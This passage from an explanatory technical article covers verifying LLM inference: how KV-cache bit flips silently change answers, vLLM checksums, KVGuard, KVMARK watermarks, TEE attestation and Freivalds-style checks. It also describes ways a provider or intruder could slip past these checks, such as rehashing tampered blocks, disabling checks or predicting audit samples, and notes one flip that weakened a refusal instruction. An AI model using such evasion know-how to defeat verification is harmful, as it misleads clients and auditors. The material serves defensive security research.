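# Trusted verifiers for LLM inference: where they run, how tampering can slip past a check, and how audits stay unpredictable

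## How a served model uses its cache, and what a verifier has to establish

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most people who use an LLM send a prompt to a company that runs the model on its own machines and returns an answer. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and the company controls every step of it. Verifiable inference is the part of computer security that checks from outside whether the company used the model it advertised, computed the answer properly and returned it unchanged. A trusted verifier is the component that does the checking, and the company must be unable to alter it.

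*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can save money by advertising a model with 405 billion parameters and serving one with 70 billion, or by serving a quantized copy, whose numbers take up fewer bits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a provider can plant biases and backdoors. An intruder who takes over the machines can do any of this without the provider's knowledge.

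Reading the answers is a poor way to find out whether a provider ran the model it promised. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from the text of their quantized copies, and accuracy stayed between 48 and 52 percent, no better than guessing. They also put 100 questions to commercial services with the models' randomness switched off and compared the answers with those of their own copies of two small models. The answers never matched exactly, which they attribute to non-deterministic GPU arithmetic and differences between the providers' software. Whether an answer looks plausible or matches a reference copy is therefore only weak evidence of whether the provider cheated, and stronger evidence has to come from inside the computation.

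### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

Most current LLMs are transformers, stacks of layers in which each token's representation draws on those of the tokens before it. The mechanism is attention. For every token, each attention head in each layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. With d as the length of the vectors:

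o = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of inference. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, and a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. In decoding, it writes the answer token by token. Each decoding step computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, but it also needs the keys and values of every earlier token. The serving software stores these in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows by one entry per token, and the model reads the accumulated entries at every step.

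Nothing in the formula tests whether the stored keys and values are still the numbers that prefill produced. Take a single head with three entries in its cache:

| Cache entry | exp(q·k/√d) | Weight | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 6 | 0.6 | (1, 0) |
| Token 2 | 3 | 0.3 | (0, 1) |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0.1 | (0, 1) |

The output is (0.6, 0.4). If the first coordinate is the score of "yes" as the next token and the second is the score of "no", the model generates "yes". Suppose someone halves one number in the cache, changing the stored value of token 1 from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). The weights don't change, but the output becomes (0.3, 0.4), and the model generates "no". In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in KV caches, 1.0 and 0.5 differ by a single bit. Tampering with a key affects the output less directly, because it shifts all the weights at once. If the 6 in the table falls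 to 2, the weights become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the output is about (0.33, 0.67), and the model again generates "no".

A real model combines many heads over dozens of layers, and one altered number may or may not change the next token. If it does, the model generates later tokens from a context that includes the wrong one. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) found that the text stayed fluent after most single-bit changes.

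### The life of a cache block

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, divides the GPU memory that it sets aside for the cache into blocks, by default of 16 tokens each. Ozeri and Harnik, in *Inside vLLM’s New KV Offloading Connector*, put the size of a block at roughly 0.5 to 2 MB for common models.

Suppose a firm's customer-service assistant starts every conversation with the same long instructions. The first request triggers prefill, and the GPU writes the keys and values for the instructions into fresh blocks. Because a token's keys and values do not depend on later tokens, they are the same whatever the customer asks, and the next request can reuse them. To allow this reuse, vLLM labels each full block with a hash, a short string that changes when the data it is computed from change. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, each block's hash is computed from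 the preceding block's hash, the tokens in the block and a few extras, such as a hash of any image in the prompt.

When another request arrives, the scheduler hashes its prompt block by block and reuses stored blocks until it reaches one that isn't stored. Only full blocks can be reused, so with blocks of four tokens, a prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses two blocks and recomputes the rest. A counter on each block records how many requests are using it. When the count reaches zero, the block joins a queue for eviction, but it can still be reused until vLLM needs the space. The blocks of a common prompt prefix can therefore remain in memory indefinitely.

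A block's label depends on its tokens, not on its stored keys and values, so if those keys and values change, the block keeps its label and still serves hits. Every request that hits the block reads the same physical copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura call these reliably shared blocks "prefix blocks" and describe finished blocks as immutable only by convention, because vLLM never overwrites them but the GPU memory stays writable.

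GPU memory is scarce, so serving systems also store cache blocks elsewhere. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that copies blocks from the GPU to the host computer's main memory, and from there to disks, network storage or other machines. When a request needs a block again, the block returns through host memory from the first tier that holds it, and one prompt's blocks may come from several places. File names on disk are derived from the token sequences, so all servers that mount the same directory share the files. In PegaFlow, presented by vLLM (2026), a separate service manages the cache and keeps it when the serving process restarts. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) includes a layout in which the GPU exchanges blocks directly with a solid-state drive, bypassing host memory. These systems have no common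 point at which a verifier could inspect every block.

The share of a request that comes from the cache depends on the workload. *SARP* (2026) cites traces of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in which 95.7% of input tokens hit the prefix cache. For such agents, nearly all of the context the model reads was computed earlier, possibly on another machine, and may have been in storage since.

### Who controls what

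The client writes the prompt and receives the answer but controls nothing in between. The operator is whoever controls the serving machines, whether the company, a dishonest employee or an intruder. An operator can replace the operating system, read and write ordinary memory and storage, hold back network messages and switch machines off. The serving process is the software, such as vLLM, that schedules requests, selects the cache blocks each request reads and returns the answers. The operator can replace it with a modified version unless something prevents this. The verifier issues the verdict that the client, or an auditor acting for the client, relies on.

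Designs assume different adversaries. Yamamoto and Matsuura assume a milder one, a fellow customer on the same GPU who flips bits in memory without any special privileges. Jin and colleagues assume the provider itself is hostile, controls everything outside the protected hardware and knows exactly how the checks work. A defence that works against the fellow customer can be useless against the provider. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, separates the developer who trains a model from the deployer who serves it, and notes that the deployer could lie about the model's identity or subvert the evidence. Ansari's survey rates none of its twenty governance mechanisms as adequate against a deployer with the capabilities of a state.

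*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines the standard vocabulary for this kind of evidence. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party acts on the result. In LLM serving, the client is the relying party. The verifiers proposed for inference often also repeat part of the computation.

### Four claims

"The inference was correct" bundles together four claims, and a system can satisfy some of them while violating the others.

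A verifier has to establish, among other things, that the serving process loaded the right model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that runs inside a protected virtual machine, hashes the weights it has loaded, and puts the hash into signed evidence. Clients trust the hash because they can inspect the code that computed it.

Even with the right weights in memory, a machine can skip a layer or substitute an intermediate result. It can also compute correctly from a corrupted cache. In the example above, after the 1 has turned into 0.5, every multiplication and every average is still right, so a verifier that repeats the step from the altered cache will also get "no" and find nothing wrong. Conversely, a block can match its hash and still be wrong if a cheaper model filled it before the operator hashed it. Jin and colleagues likewise distinguish the integrity of stored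 data, which they check by comparing hashes, from the correctness of computation, which they check by running it again. They treat integrity as a precondition of correctness, since a rerun from corrupted records proves little.

Finally, a verifier has to check delivery, because an operator can compute the right answer and send a different one. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway in protected hardware that relayed 30 live requests to a commercial model. The client received and accepted a signed closing record for each request. These records cover the path the answer took, but not what happened on the provider's own GPUs.

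### Hashes, commitments and attestation

A good cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256), and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. An operator can therefore use a hash as a commitment, handing over the hash now and the data later, so that the verifier can tell whether the data changed in between. This only works if the operator has to choose the hash before learning what the verifier wants to see.

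The usual tool for checking large data is a Merkle tree. Tinfoil (2026), which sells inference on protected hardware, gives the example of 140 GB of model weights. Software splits the weights into 4 KB pieces, hashes each piece, hashes those hashes together in groups, and repeats this until one 32-byte root remains. Anyone who holds the root can check a single piece using the few hashes on the path from that piece to the root, without reading the rest of the weights.

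If the hashing and comparing happen on the operator's machine, the operator can fake them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a part of a processor, or an entire virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never holds, detects any tampering with that memory, and signs a statement of what code the machine started with. The protected zone ends at the edge of the processor chip, so a GPU in the same server lies outside it unless the GPU has its own TEE, as some recent NVIDIA models do.

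TEEs rely on assumptions that a hostile operator can violate. SEV-SNP does not protect against someone who probes the memory bus or tampers with the chip's voltage, so its security depends on the company that houses the hardware. Asad and colleagues note that this is typically the same company whose software SEV-SNP is meant to guard against. They also report that researchers extracted the root secret from the first generation of these chips, which is enough to forge signed statements on affected machines.

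Attestation produces the signed statement. In SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the chip computes a measurement while the virtual machine loads. For each page of memory, it hashes together the measurement so far and the page's contents, address and permissions, so changing one byte or the loading order changes the final value. Once running, the virtual machine can request a report that contains this value and is signed with a key derived from secrets in the chip. The report also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill. A client can send a random number and check that the field contains it, which prevents the replay of an old report. The virtual machine can also put a hash of its encryption key in the field, which shows the client that the connection ends inside the protected machine.

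The measurement covers the firmware, operating-system kernel, start-up options and the processor's initial state. It leaves out files that the system opens after booting, code that it downloads, and any change to memory while it runs. A fresh random number shows that the report is recent, but the measurement inside is still the one from launch. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) makes the same criticism of basic attestation in commercial clouds, where customers often see little or none of the code that runs.

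Tinfoil protects model weights by measuring the mechanism that checks them. The measurement covers the start-up options, which include the root hash of the weights, and a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks every read from the disk against that hash. The server therefore cannot load weights that differ from the published ones. This works because weights are read-only and can be hashed in advance. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer protects them.

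This does not work for the KV cache, because the cache does not exist at start-up, its contents depend on later prompts, and it grows as the model generates text. Evidence about it has to come from a check that runs during serving or from records that the serving process makes at the time.

### Two kinds of sampling

"Sampling" has two meanings in this field, and some designs involve both. The first is token sampling, which happens during text generation. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving process draws one at random. A verifier that reruns the request with a different draw will get a different answer even if the operator is honest, so it needs either a record of the draw or a way to compare the probabilities.

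Audit sampling means choosing what to check, since checking everything is impractical. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses both commitments and audit sampling. The server records the scores behind each token it picks and sends the client a commitment to them. An auditor posing as an ordinary customer submits random queries, then reveals its identity after each answer and demands proof.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the operator tampers with one of them on every request, and the verifier picks four layers at random for each audit. One audit has a 4/32, or 12.5 percent, chance of catching the tampering. Twenty independent audits have a 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93 percent, chance of catching it at least once. An operator who knows the four layers beforehand can tamper with a different one and never be caught. Even an unpredictable audit provides little assurance about any one answer. *Seal, Then Sample*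 (2026), which lets the verifier set the policy for choosing layers, explicitly denies that a low-coverage proof authenticates a whole inference.

### Four places for a verifier

A check adds the least overhead when it runs inside the serving process. Yamamoto and Matsuura add a hash of the stored numbers themselves to vLLM's blocks and recompute it at every cache hit. This check can read every block directly, but anyone who can modify vLLM, including the operator, can remove it.

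Running the check on a protected processor beside the GPU keeps it out of the operator's control. In VeriAttn, by Chen and colleagues, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor verifies the attention results that an ordinary, untrusted GPU returns. The TEE's protected memory holds any part of the cache that doesn't fit in GPU memory. This design works with any GPU, and its main overhead is the traffic between the two chips.

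A third approach runs the whole serving stack on attested hardware. In Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, such a machine starts its firmware and then its kernel, checks the configuration, and then checks the weights. The client verifies the evidence about the code, but no step repeats the model's arithmetic, so the client has to trust the code to compute correctly, and attestation would not reveal a bug in it.

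The check can also happen later. In AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, the provider runs the model at close to full speed on ordinary accelerators, stores the intermediate results at the boundaries between groups of layers, and sends the client their hashes. The client later picks a few groups for a separate TEE to recompute. This requires little change to the provider's hardware, but the client may have acted on the answer before a discrepancy is found.

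These designs differ in how well they ensure three things: that the GPU uses the same data the verifier checked, that the operator can't predict what the verifier will check, and that the operator can't hide a failed check. If the verifier compares hashes in host memory, for instance, a block can change after the check but before the GPU reads it. The risk of prediction is greatest when the verifier inspects only a sample, and it depends on who supplies the random numbers and when. In all four places where the verifier can run, the operator still carries its messages and can cut its power, and no TEE guarantees that a verdict will arrive. If a client accepts answers without a verdict, the operator can hide failed checks by dropping the bad verdicts.

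## Checking cache blocks inside the serving software

The serving process tracks which blocks are complete, which requests share them and when the next request is about to reuse one. A check inside this process needs no special hardware and can discard and recompute a damaged block before the model reads it. The check is worth running if damaged blocks do enough harm, which Yamamoto and Matsuura measured in two studies.

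### What one flipped bit does

In the first study, Yamamoto and Matsuura ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM and gave every request the same opening instructions, which were about 103 tokens long and filled six prefix blocks. In each trial they recorded the model's answers, flipped one bit of one stored value in those blocks, sent the same requests again and compared the answers token by token. They turned token sampling off, and in 60 control trials without a flip every answer was identical, so any difference in the other trials came from the flip. They made the flips in software, which let them choose the exact bit.

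A bfloat16 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale and seven mantissa bits that set its digits. The study ran 150 trials at each of the 16 bit positions, 2,400 in all. At 13 positions, the text became nonsense in only one of 1,950 trials, but many answers changed. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit, which shifts a value by less than 1 percent, changed 20 percent of the answers. Flipping the lowest exponent bit, which turned 1.0 into 0.5 in the earlier worked example, changed 45 percent. In one trial, the example names for an atom changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Only flips of the highest exponent bit usually turned the text into nonsense, in 127 of 150 trials, because they can turn a value into infinity.

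The damage affected only the requests that shared the block. In 120 further trials, the answers to a second group of requests with different opening instructions were identical before and after the flip.

To test whether the effect fades, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests in a row, repeating this 240 times across two models. Over these 24,000 requests, the share of altered answers showed no significant decline, and vLLM never evicted the damaged block. No block served more than 100 requests after its flip, so the result doesn't directly cover a block that serves thousands. But vLLM never rewrites a finished block, so nothing obvious would undo the damage.

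An altered answer can still be correct, so Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, scored the answers for correctness. They flipped either the highest mantissa bit, which changes a value by a quarter to a half, or the sign bit, at 30 random places in the shared blocks. The table gives the results for the mantissa bit, counting only questions the model answered correctly before the flip. Flipping the sign bit gave nearly the same results.

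| Task | Answers that changed | Share of changed answers that became wrong | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.023 | 0.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64% | 0.060 | 3.8% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.5% | 0.59 | 0.3% |

A flip does about twelve times as much harm per request on MMLU-Pro as on TriviaQA, despite TriviaQA's higher figure of 0.59, because it changes only about one trivia answer in 190. The 0.59 is also somewhat too high, since the automatic scoring rejected answers such as "Tamar River" where the reference was "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the answers themselves, they put it at 0.47. Some of the 3.8 percent on MMLU-Pro is close to normal behaviour. Grouping the requests into different batches, with no flip, made 1.5 percent of the answers wrong, because the GPU's rounding depends on the batch.

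They also tested whether a flip could weaken an instruction. The shared prompt told the model to refuse medical questions, and 100 test requests asked for medical advice. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model refused as instructed but then made a medical claim. All of these failures occurred on two of the 100 requests, so they show that this can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

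The total damage is the rate in the last column multiplied by the number of requests that read the block. Most blocks are read by few requests. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite traces from one large provider in which 99 percent of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds. Blocks holding system prompts, the fixed instructions an application puts before every conversation, stayed in use for up to 20 hours.

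### Why monitoring the answers misses it

Providers can monitor their models' answers for signs of trouble, such as repetition or improbable text. This catches collapses caused by damage to the highest exponent bit, but almost nothing else. To notice that "Oxygen" has replaced "Helium", the provider would need the answer from an undamaged cache, which means running the request again. Service-wide averages won't reveal much either if the damage affects only users of one prompt.

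The wrong answers are also hard to tell from the model's usual mistakes, because almost all of them are on questions the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. Yamamoto and Matsuura asked the model each question 16 times with token sampling on and called a question fragile if the model got it wrong at least once. On TriviaQA, 11 percent of the questions were fragile, and they accounted for all 204 cases in which a flip made a correct answer wrong. On MMLU-Pro, fragile questions accounted for 627 of 659 such cases.

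Checking the format of the answers helps only on MMLU-Pro, where 303 of the 659 spoiled answers lacked the required closing tag. On the other tasks, every spoiled answer kept the required format. Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that providers should look for flips in the cached blocks, and their data support this, at least for the one model and one prompt on which they measured harm.

Someone with write access to the cache can change much more than a single bit. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced parts of the cache during a conversation. The model changed the subject in 64 of the 324 settings they tested, although the visible prompt stayed the same. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, altered keys instead of values in older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and a question-answering score fell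 from 77.4 to 7.2.

A cache can also fail when every stored number is intact. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues showed that collisions between cache labels could make a serving program answer one prompt using another prompt's blocks. Developers of six programs acknowledged the flaws, and the vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix developers have fixed theirs.

### Hash, compare, recompute

Yamamoto and Matsuura's proposed countermeasure adds about 100 lines of code to vLLM and works alongside the token-based label that vLLM already gives each block.

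vLLM registers a full prefix block for reuse slightly before the GPU has finished writing it, so the new code waits for the model's current step to finish before copying the block's keys and values for all layers to the host computer's memory. It then computes their SHA-256 hash and stores it with the block's other metadata.

When a later request hits the block, the code copies the keys and values again, hashes them and compares the result with the stored hash. If the hashes match, the request uses the block. Otherwise, vLLM evicts the block and recomputes it from the prompt and the model's weights, which takes one prefill pass and slightly delays the answer. GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable, so the new block may differ from the original in a few low-order bits, and the answer may not match the earlier one word for word.

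Suppose 10,000 requests like those in MMLU-Pro read a damaged block, and the model would have answered all of them correctly. At a rate of 3.8 percent, about 380 of them get a wrong answer. With the check in place, at most one batch of requests can read the damaged block, and only if the flip happens between the check and the GPU's read. A batch of 32 would get about one wrong answer.

In the test, the code found all 120 flips that Yamamoto and Matsuura injected. It raised no false alarms in the test or in 3,000 further requests without flips. Any change to a block changes its SHA-256 hash, so this result mainly confirms that the code copies the right data and looks up the right hash. The model generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it. A check can't make a model faster, so the difference is noise.

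The speed test was an easy one, however. It ran one request at a time, on a workstation whose processor and GPU share the same memory. In most servers the GPU has its own memory, and every check has to move the block across the connection between the two chips. For Qwen3-8B a block takes up

2 (keys and values) × 36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 16 tokens × 2 bytes = 2.25 MiB.

The six shared blocks in the test totaled 13.5 MiB. A processor can hash that in a few hundredths of a second, while generating an answer of 128 tokens took about nine seconds, so any slowdown would have been hard to see. If a coding agent reuses 100,000 tokens of context, the server would have to copy and hash 6,250 blocks, or nearly 14 GiB, every time the agent calls the model. Many agents running at once would multiply this. Yamamoto and Matsuura call their measured overhead a lower bound. They suggest hashing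 on the GPU, which would avoid the copying, but they haven't built it. The check adds little time for short system prompts, but nobody has measured how much it adds for the long contexts where the cache matters most.

### Why the vLLM maintainers declined the patch

Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers on 8 April 2026 and supplied a patch. The maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

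Yamamoto and Matsuura consider Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attacker has to be another customer on the same GPU, and the GPU must have GDDR6 memory and no hardware partition between customers. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, some workstation GPUs that cloud providers rent out meet these conditions. Nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on GPUs with HBM, the memory in high-end data-centre models such as NVIDIA's H100. Other researchers have flipped a bit in the short-lived cache of a single request, but nobody has yet flipped one in a long-lived prefix block.

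The flips must also get past error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits stored with the data that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Some cloud providers leave ECC off because it takes up memory and reduces speed. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, relayed new guidance from NVIDIA in August and noted that ECC had stopped two earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. But *GPUThor* (2026) has since described an attack that causes at least 500 times as many flips as earlier ones, including groups of flips that ECC can't correct. ECC still lets the system detect most of these flips. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite a count of 94 detected errors to one silent corruption on one GPU model.

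In their second study, the researchers raised their own severity score for the flaw from 1.8 to 5.3 on a standard 10-point scale. Silent flips alone would score 2.5. Much of the increase reflects the chance that an attacker flips the highest exponent bit and makes the service useless, which the provider would soon notice.

The refusal looks reasonable as a judgment about Rowhammer in 2026, but there are other reasons to use the checksum. Memory chips also flip bits by accident, which changes the model's answers in the same way as a deliberate flip. Errors in the serving software can overwrite blocks too, and have done so many times.

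### KVGuard: who may use a block

vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, keep all their cache blocks in one reserved region of GPU memory. A block table records which blocks belong to which request. If an entry in the table is out of date, a request can read or overwrite another request's data. Ordinary memory-checking tools don't notice, because the address still lies inside the reserved region.

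*KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 bugs of this kind from the two programs' patch histories. It illustrates one vLLM bug with two requests that both begin "It is". The scheduler moves one request's writing position back into their shared block, so the keys and values for that request's next word, "job", overwrite those for "is". From then on, every request that reuses the prefix reads "job" where its prompt has "is".

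Their tool, KVGuard, keeps a small record for each block. The record lists which requests may read or write the block, and which of its entries contain data written since the serving process last assigned it. KVGuard consults these records at five points:

1. when the serving process assigns, shares or frees a block
2. when it fills in the block table in host memory
3. when it prepares the GPU's copy of the table
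4. when code on the GPU looks up a block in that copy
5. when code on the GPU reads or writes the block itself

In the "It is" example, both requests have read-only permission once they share the block, so KVGuard reports the write at the fifth point.

Cheong and colleagues reran each of the 29 bugs on both the faulty and repaired versions of the software. KVGuard reported a violation on every faulty version and on none of the repaired ones. In one of these runs, it counted 276 accesses to other requests' blocks, and 30 of 64 answers differed from those of the repaired version. Most of the bugs produced no visible symptom when rerun. KVGuard also found eight previously unreported bugs, three in vLLM and five in SGLang.

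On a 14-billion-parameter model, KVGuard increased the time per generated token by an average of 3.0 percent in vLLM and 7.4 percent in SGLang. On a 1-billion-parameter model with long prompts, generation took seven to eleven times as long. Cheong and colleagues therefore recommend using it to test new software, investigate incidents and check a small sample of production machines, and advise against running it everywhere all the time.

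KVGuard and the checksum catch different problems. A flipped bit involves no forbidden access, so KVGuard doesn't detect it. The checksum would catch the "job" overwrite when the next request hit the block, but it wouldn't show which request or line of code was responsible. Another of the 29 bugs left a block unfilled while marking it as computed. That block's checksum would match because it would be computed from whatever the memory happened to contain. KVGuard catches this bug because its record shows no writes to those entries. Neither tool detects the label collisions that Wu and colleagues found, where an intact block goes to the wrong prompt.

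### KVMARK: who made a cache

Some experimental systems consist of several copies of a model, called agents, that pass each other their KV caches instead of text. People can't read these caches, so an agent needs another way to tell whether the one it receives is genuine. In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) propose hiding a watermark in the cache's numbers. The system's operator derives a separate key for each agent from a master secret. The key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value vector, and the agent slightly raises or lowers each one in a pattern that also depends on the key. The operator's verification module calculates how strongly the received numbers follow this pattern, and the cache passes if the score is above 0.01.

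The watermark barely affected accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, where the agents got 92.4 percent right with it and 92.0 percent without it. The check also distinguishes genuine caches from forged ones. Over 1,500 handovers, genuine caches scored at least 0.291, while checking with a wrong key gave at most 0.0070. To stop an attacker from reusing an old cache, Beheshti and Xu mix a hash of the user's question into the key. With this change, only 1 of 500 reused caches passed.

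They report 100 percent detection under every tampering attack they tried, but in these tests "detection" means that the verifier still found the watermark. All the altered caches scored above 0.01, so the verifier would have accepted them under the paper's own rule. One attack cut the share of correct answers to 1.4 percent but left the score at 0.302, close to the normal average of 0.307.

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a harmless change can lower the score more than an attack does. Storing the cache in a more compact number format kept 93.0 percent of answers correct but lowered the average score to 0.296, while another of the attacks cut accuracy to 74.2 percent and left a higher score, 0.298. Beheshti and Xu could identify the altered layers by comparing scores before and after an attack over 500 examples, but a verifier that receives a single cache has no untouched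 copy to compare it with. On this evidence, the watermark shows who made a cache and for which question, but not reliably whether someone changed it afterwards.

A keyed hash does that job better, because only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one, whereas anyone can compute an ordinary hash. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) use a standard method called HMAC to attach a keyed hash to each cache an agent sends. The receiver accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The method fails if the sending agent is compromised, because that agent can attach a valid hash to a corrupted cache.

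| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Who holds the metadata or key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum in vLLM | Any change to a block's numbers after hashing | Blocks already wrong at hashing; intact blocks given to the wrong prompt | The serving process; there is no key |
| KVGuard | Forbidden accesses; reads of entries that nothing has written | Flipped bits; label collisions | The serving process, with a copy on the GPU; there is no key |
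| KVMARK | Forged caches; caches reused from another question | Many harmful changes to a genuine cache | The pipeline's operator holds the master secret and each agent its own key |
| Keyed hash (HMAC) | Any change between sender and receiver | Caches that the sender corrupted before hashing | The sending and receiving sides share a key |

### An operator who controls the process

None of these checks stops an operator who wants to cheat. To get an altered block past the checksum, the operator can write the new numbers, compute their SHA-256 hash and store it in place of the old one, so the next comparison succeeds. An even easier way is to switch off the check, which is optional in vLLM, or edit the code so that every comparison succeeds. A keyed hash wouldn't help, because the serving process needs the key at every cache hit and the operator can read the process's memory. The client wouldn't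 notice any of this, because the check sends no evidence outside the machine. Even a genuine mismatch only triggers a recomputation that the client never learns about.

Yamamoto and Matsuura designed the checksum for a different case, in which the attacker is a fellow customer who can't read or change the serving software. On a server with separate host and GPU memory, the stored hashes are in host memory, so bit flips on the GPU can't change them. In their setting, the operator relies on the result, and an honest operator has every reason to keep the check working. A check in the serving process works against accidental faults and other customers, and it needs very little new code.

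Checking cache blocks can also help an honest provider that faces outside audits. If a damaged block changes an answer, an auditor who later recomputes the answer from the prompt will get a different result and can't easily tell whether the cause was a memory fault or fraud. A provider that catches such faults as they happen will face fewer false accusations.

The reply assumes that the other customer has only ordinary privileges, which is no longer safe to assume on every GPU. *GPUThor* also includes attacks that gain higher privileges on GPUs with ECC switched on. A customer who takes over the machine this way effectively becomes its operator and can change the block, the hash and the checking code together. To withstand that attacker, or a dishonest provider, the verifier has to keep its reference data and code where the operator can't write to them.

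## Keeping a trusted copy in a protected processor beside the GPU

A TEE on a server's main processor gives the verifier memory that the operator can't write to, but it is far too slow to run a large model alone. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) therefore splits the work of image-recognition networks between the TEE and an untrusted GPU. The GPU multiplies the matrices, and the TEE checks each product before using it. The TEE does the remaining steps itself, which made up only about 1.5 percent of the computation in one network. The operator can have full control of the GPU and its drivers, because the TEE rejects wrong results. The split is worthwhile only if checking a product takes much less computation than producing it.

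### Checking a matrix product

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheap check in 1977. Suppose the TEE asks the GPU to multiply two small matrices, written here with semicolons between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3]

The GPU returns C = [4 6; 10 13], in which the last number should be 12. To test C, the TEE picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. With r = (1, 1), Br is (2, 4) and A(Br) is (10, 22), but Cr is (10, 23), so the TEE rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10) and the TEE accepts C, because the zero in r cancels the second column, which contains the error.

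Two of the four possible vectors of zeros and ones expose this error. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives the general rule that a wrong product passes one such test with probability at most 1/2, and k independent tests with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. A correct product always passes. Drawing the entries of r from a larger range makes a wrong product less likely to pass. Slalom uses two vectors with entries from about a million possible values, so a wrong layer passes about once in a trillion attempts.

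The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times instead of multiplying two matrices together. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, while the standard method of computing the product takes 69 billion.

When a model generates text, however, it processes one token at a time, so each layer multiplies its weight matrix M by a single vector x. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) points out that Freivalds' check then saves nothing, because computing rM is as much work as computing Mx. Slalom avoids this by computing rM once in advance, which is possible because a model's weights don't change. To check an answer y, the TEE compares r·y with (rM)·x, which takes one multiplication for each number in x and y. But the TEE then has to use the same r for every input and keep it secret as long as it is in use.

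### Allowing for rounding errors

Slalom rounds all weights and inputs to whole numbers, so a correct product matches exactly. This doesn't work for attention, where the exponential function produces floating-point numbers and even a correctly working GPU's results differ slightly from the TEE's. The TEE therefore has to accept small mismatches without accepting wrong answers.

Ji and colleagues' version draws the entries of the random vector w from the standard normal distribution. Let D be the difference between the true product AB and the returned C. The TEE computes Dw indirectly, as A(Bw) − Cw. Each entry of Dw is a sum of normal random numbers, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of that row of D. The TEE accepts if every entry lies within a tolerance ε. If σ is the length of the largest row of D, then

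P(accept) ≤ 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. An error as large as the tolerance passes a single test up to 68 percent of the time. An error ten times as large passes at most 8 percent of the time, and with ten independent vectors at most about once in a hundred billion.

Ji and colleagues were mainly concerned with hardware faults, whose size doesn't depend on the tolerance. But an operator can deliberately keep an error just below the tolerance, so the bound is reassuring only if errors that small are harmless.

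### How VeriAttn checks attention

Later systems applied Slalom's split to transformers, with matrix products on the GPU and everything else in the TEE. Chen and colleagues found that attention makes this slow. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each attention head in each layer produces 36 million scores, which the GPU has to send to the TEE. The TEE turns the scores into weights and sends them back.

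Their system, VeriAttn, leaves the whole attention calculation on the GPU and has the TEE check two intermediate results, the exponentials of the scores and the weighted sum of the values. The TEE keeps the complete KV cache in its protected memory, and the GPU works on a copy of some or all of it. For each new token, the two processors do the following:

1. The TEE adds the token's key and value to its own cache and, if there is room, to the GPU's copy.
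2. If the GPU's copy is full, the TEE sends the GPU some of the remaining entries for temporary use and computes attention over the rest itself.
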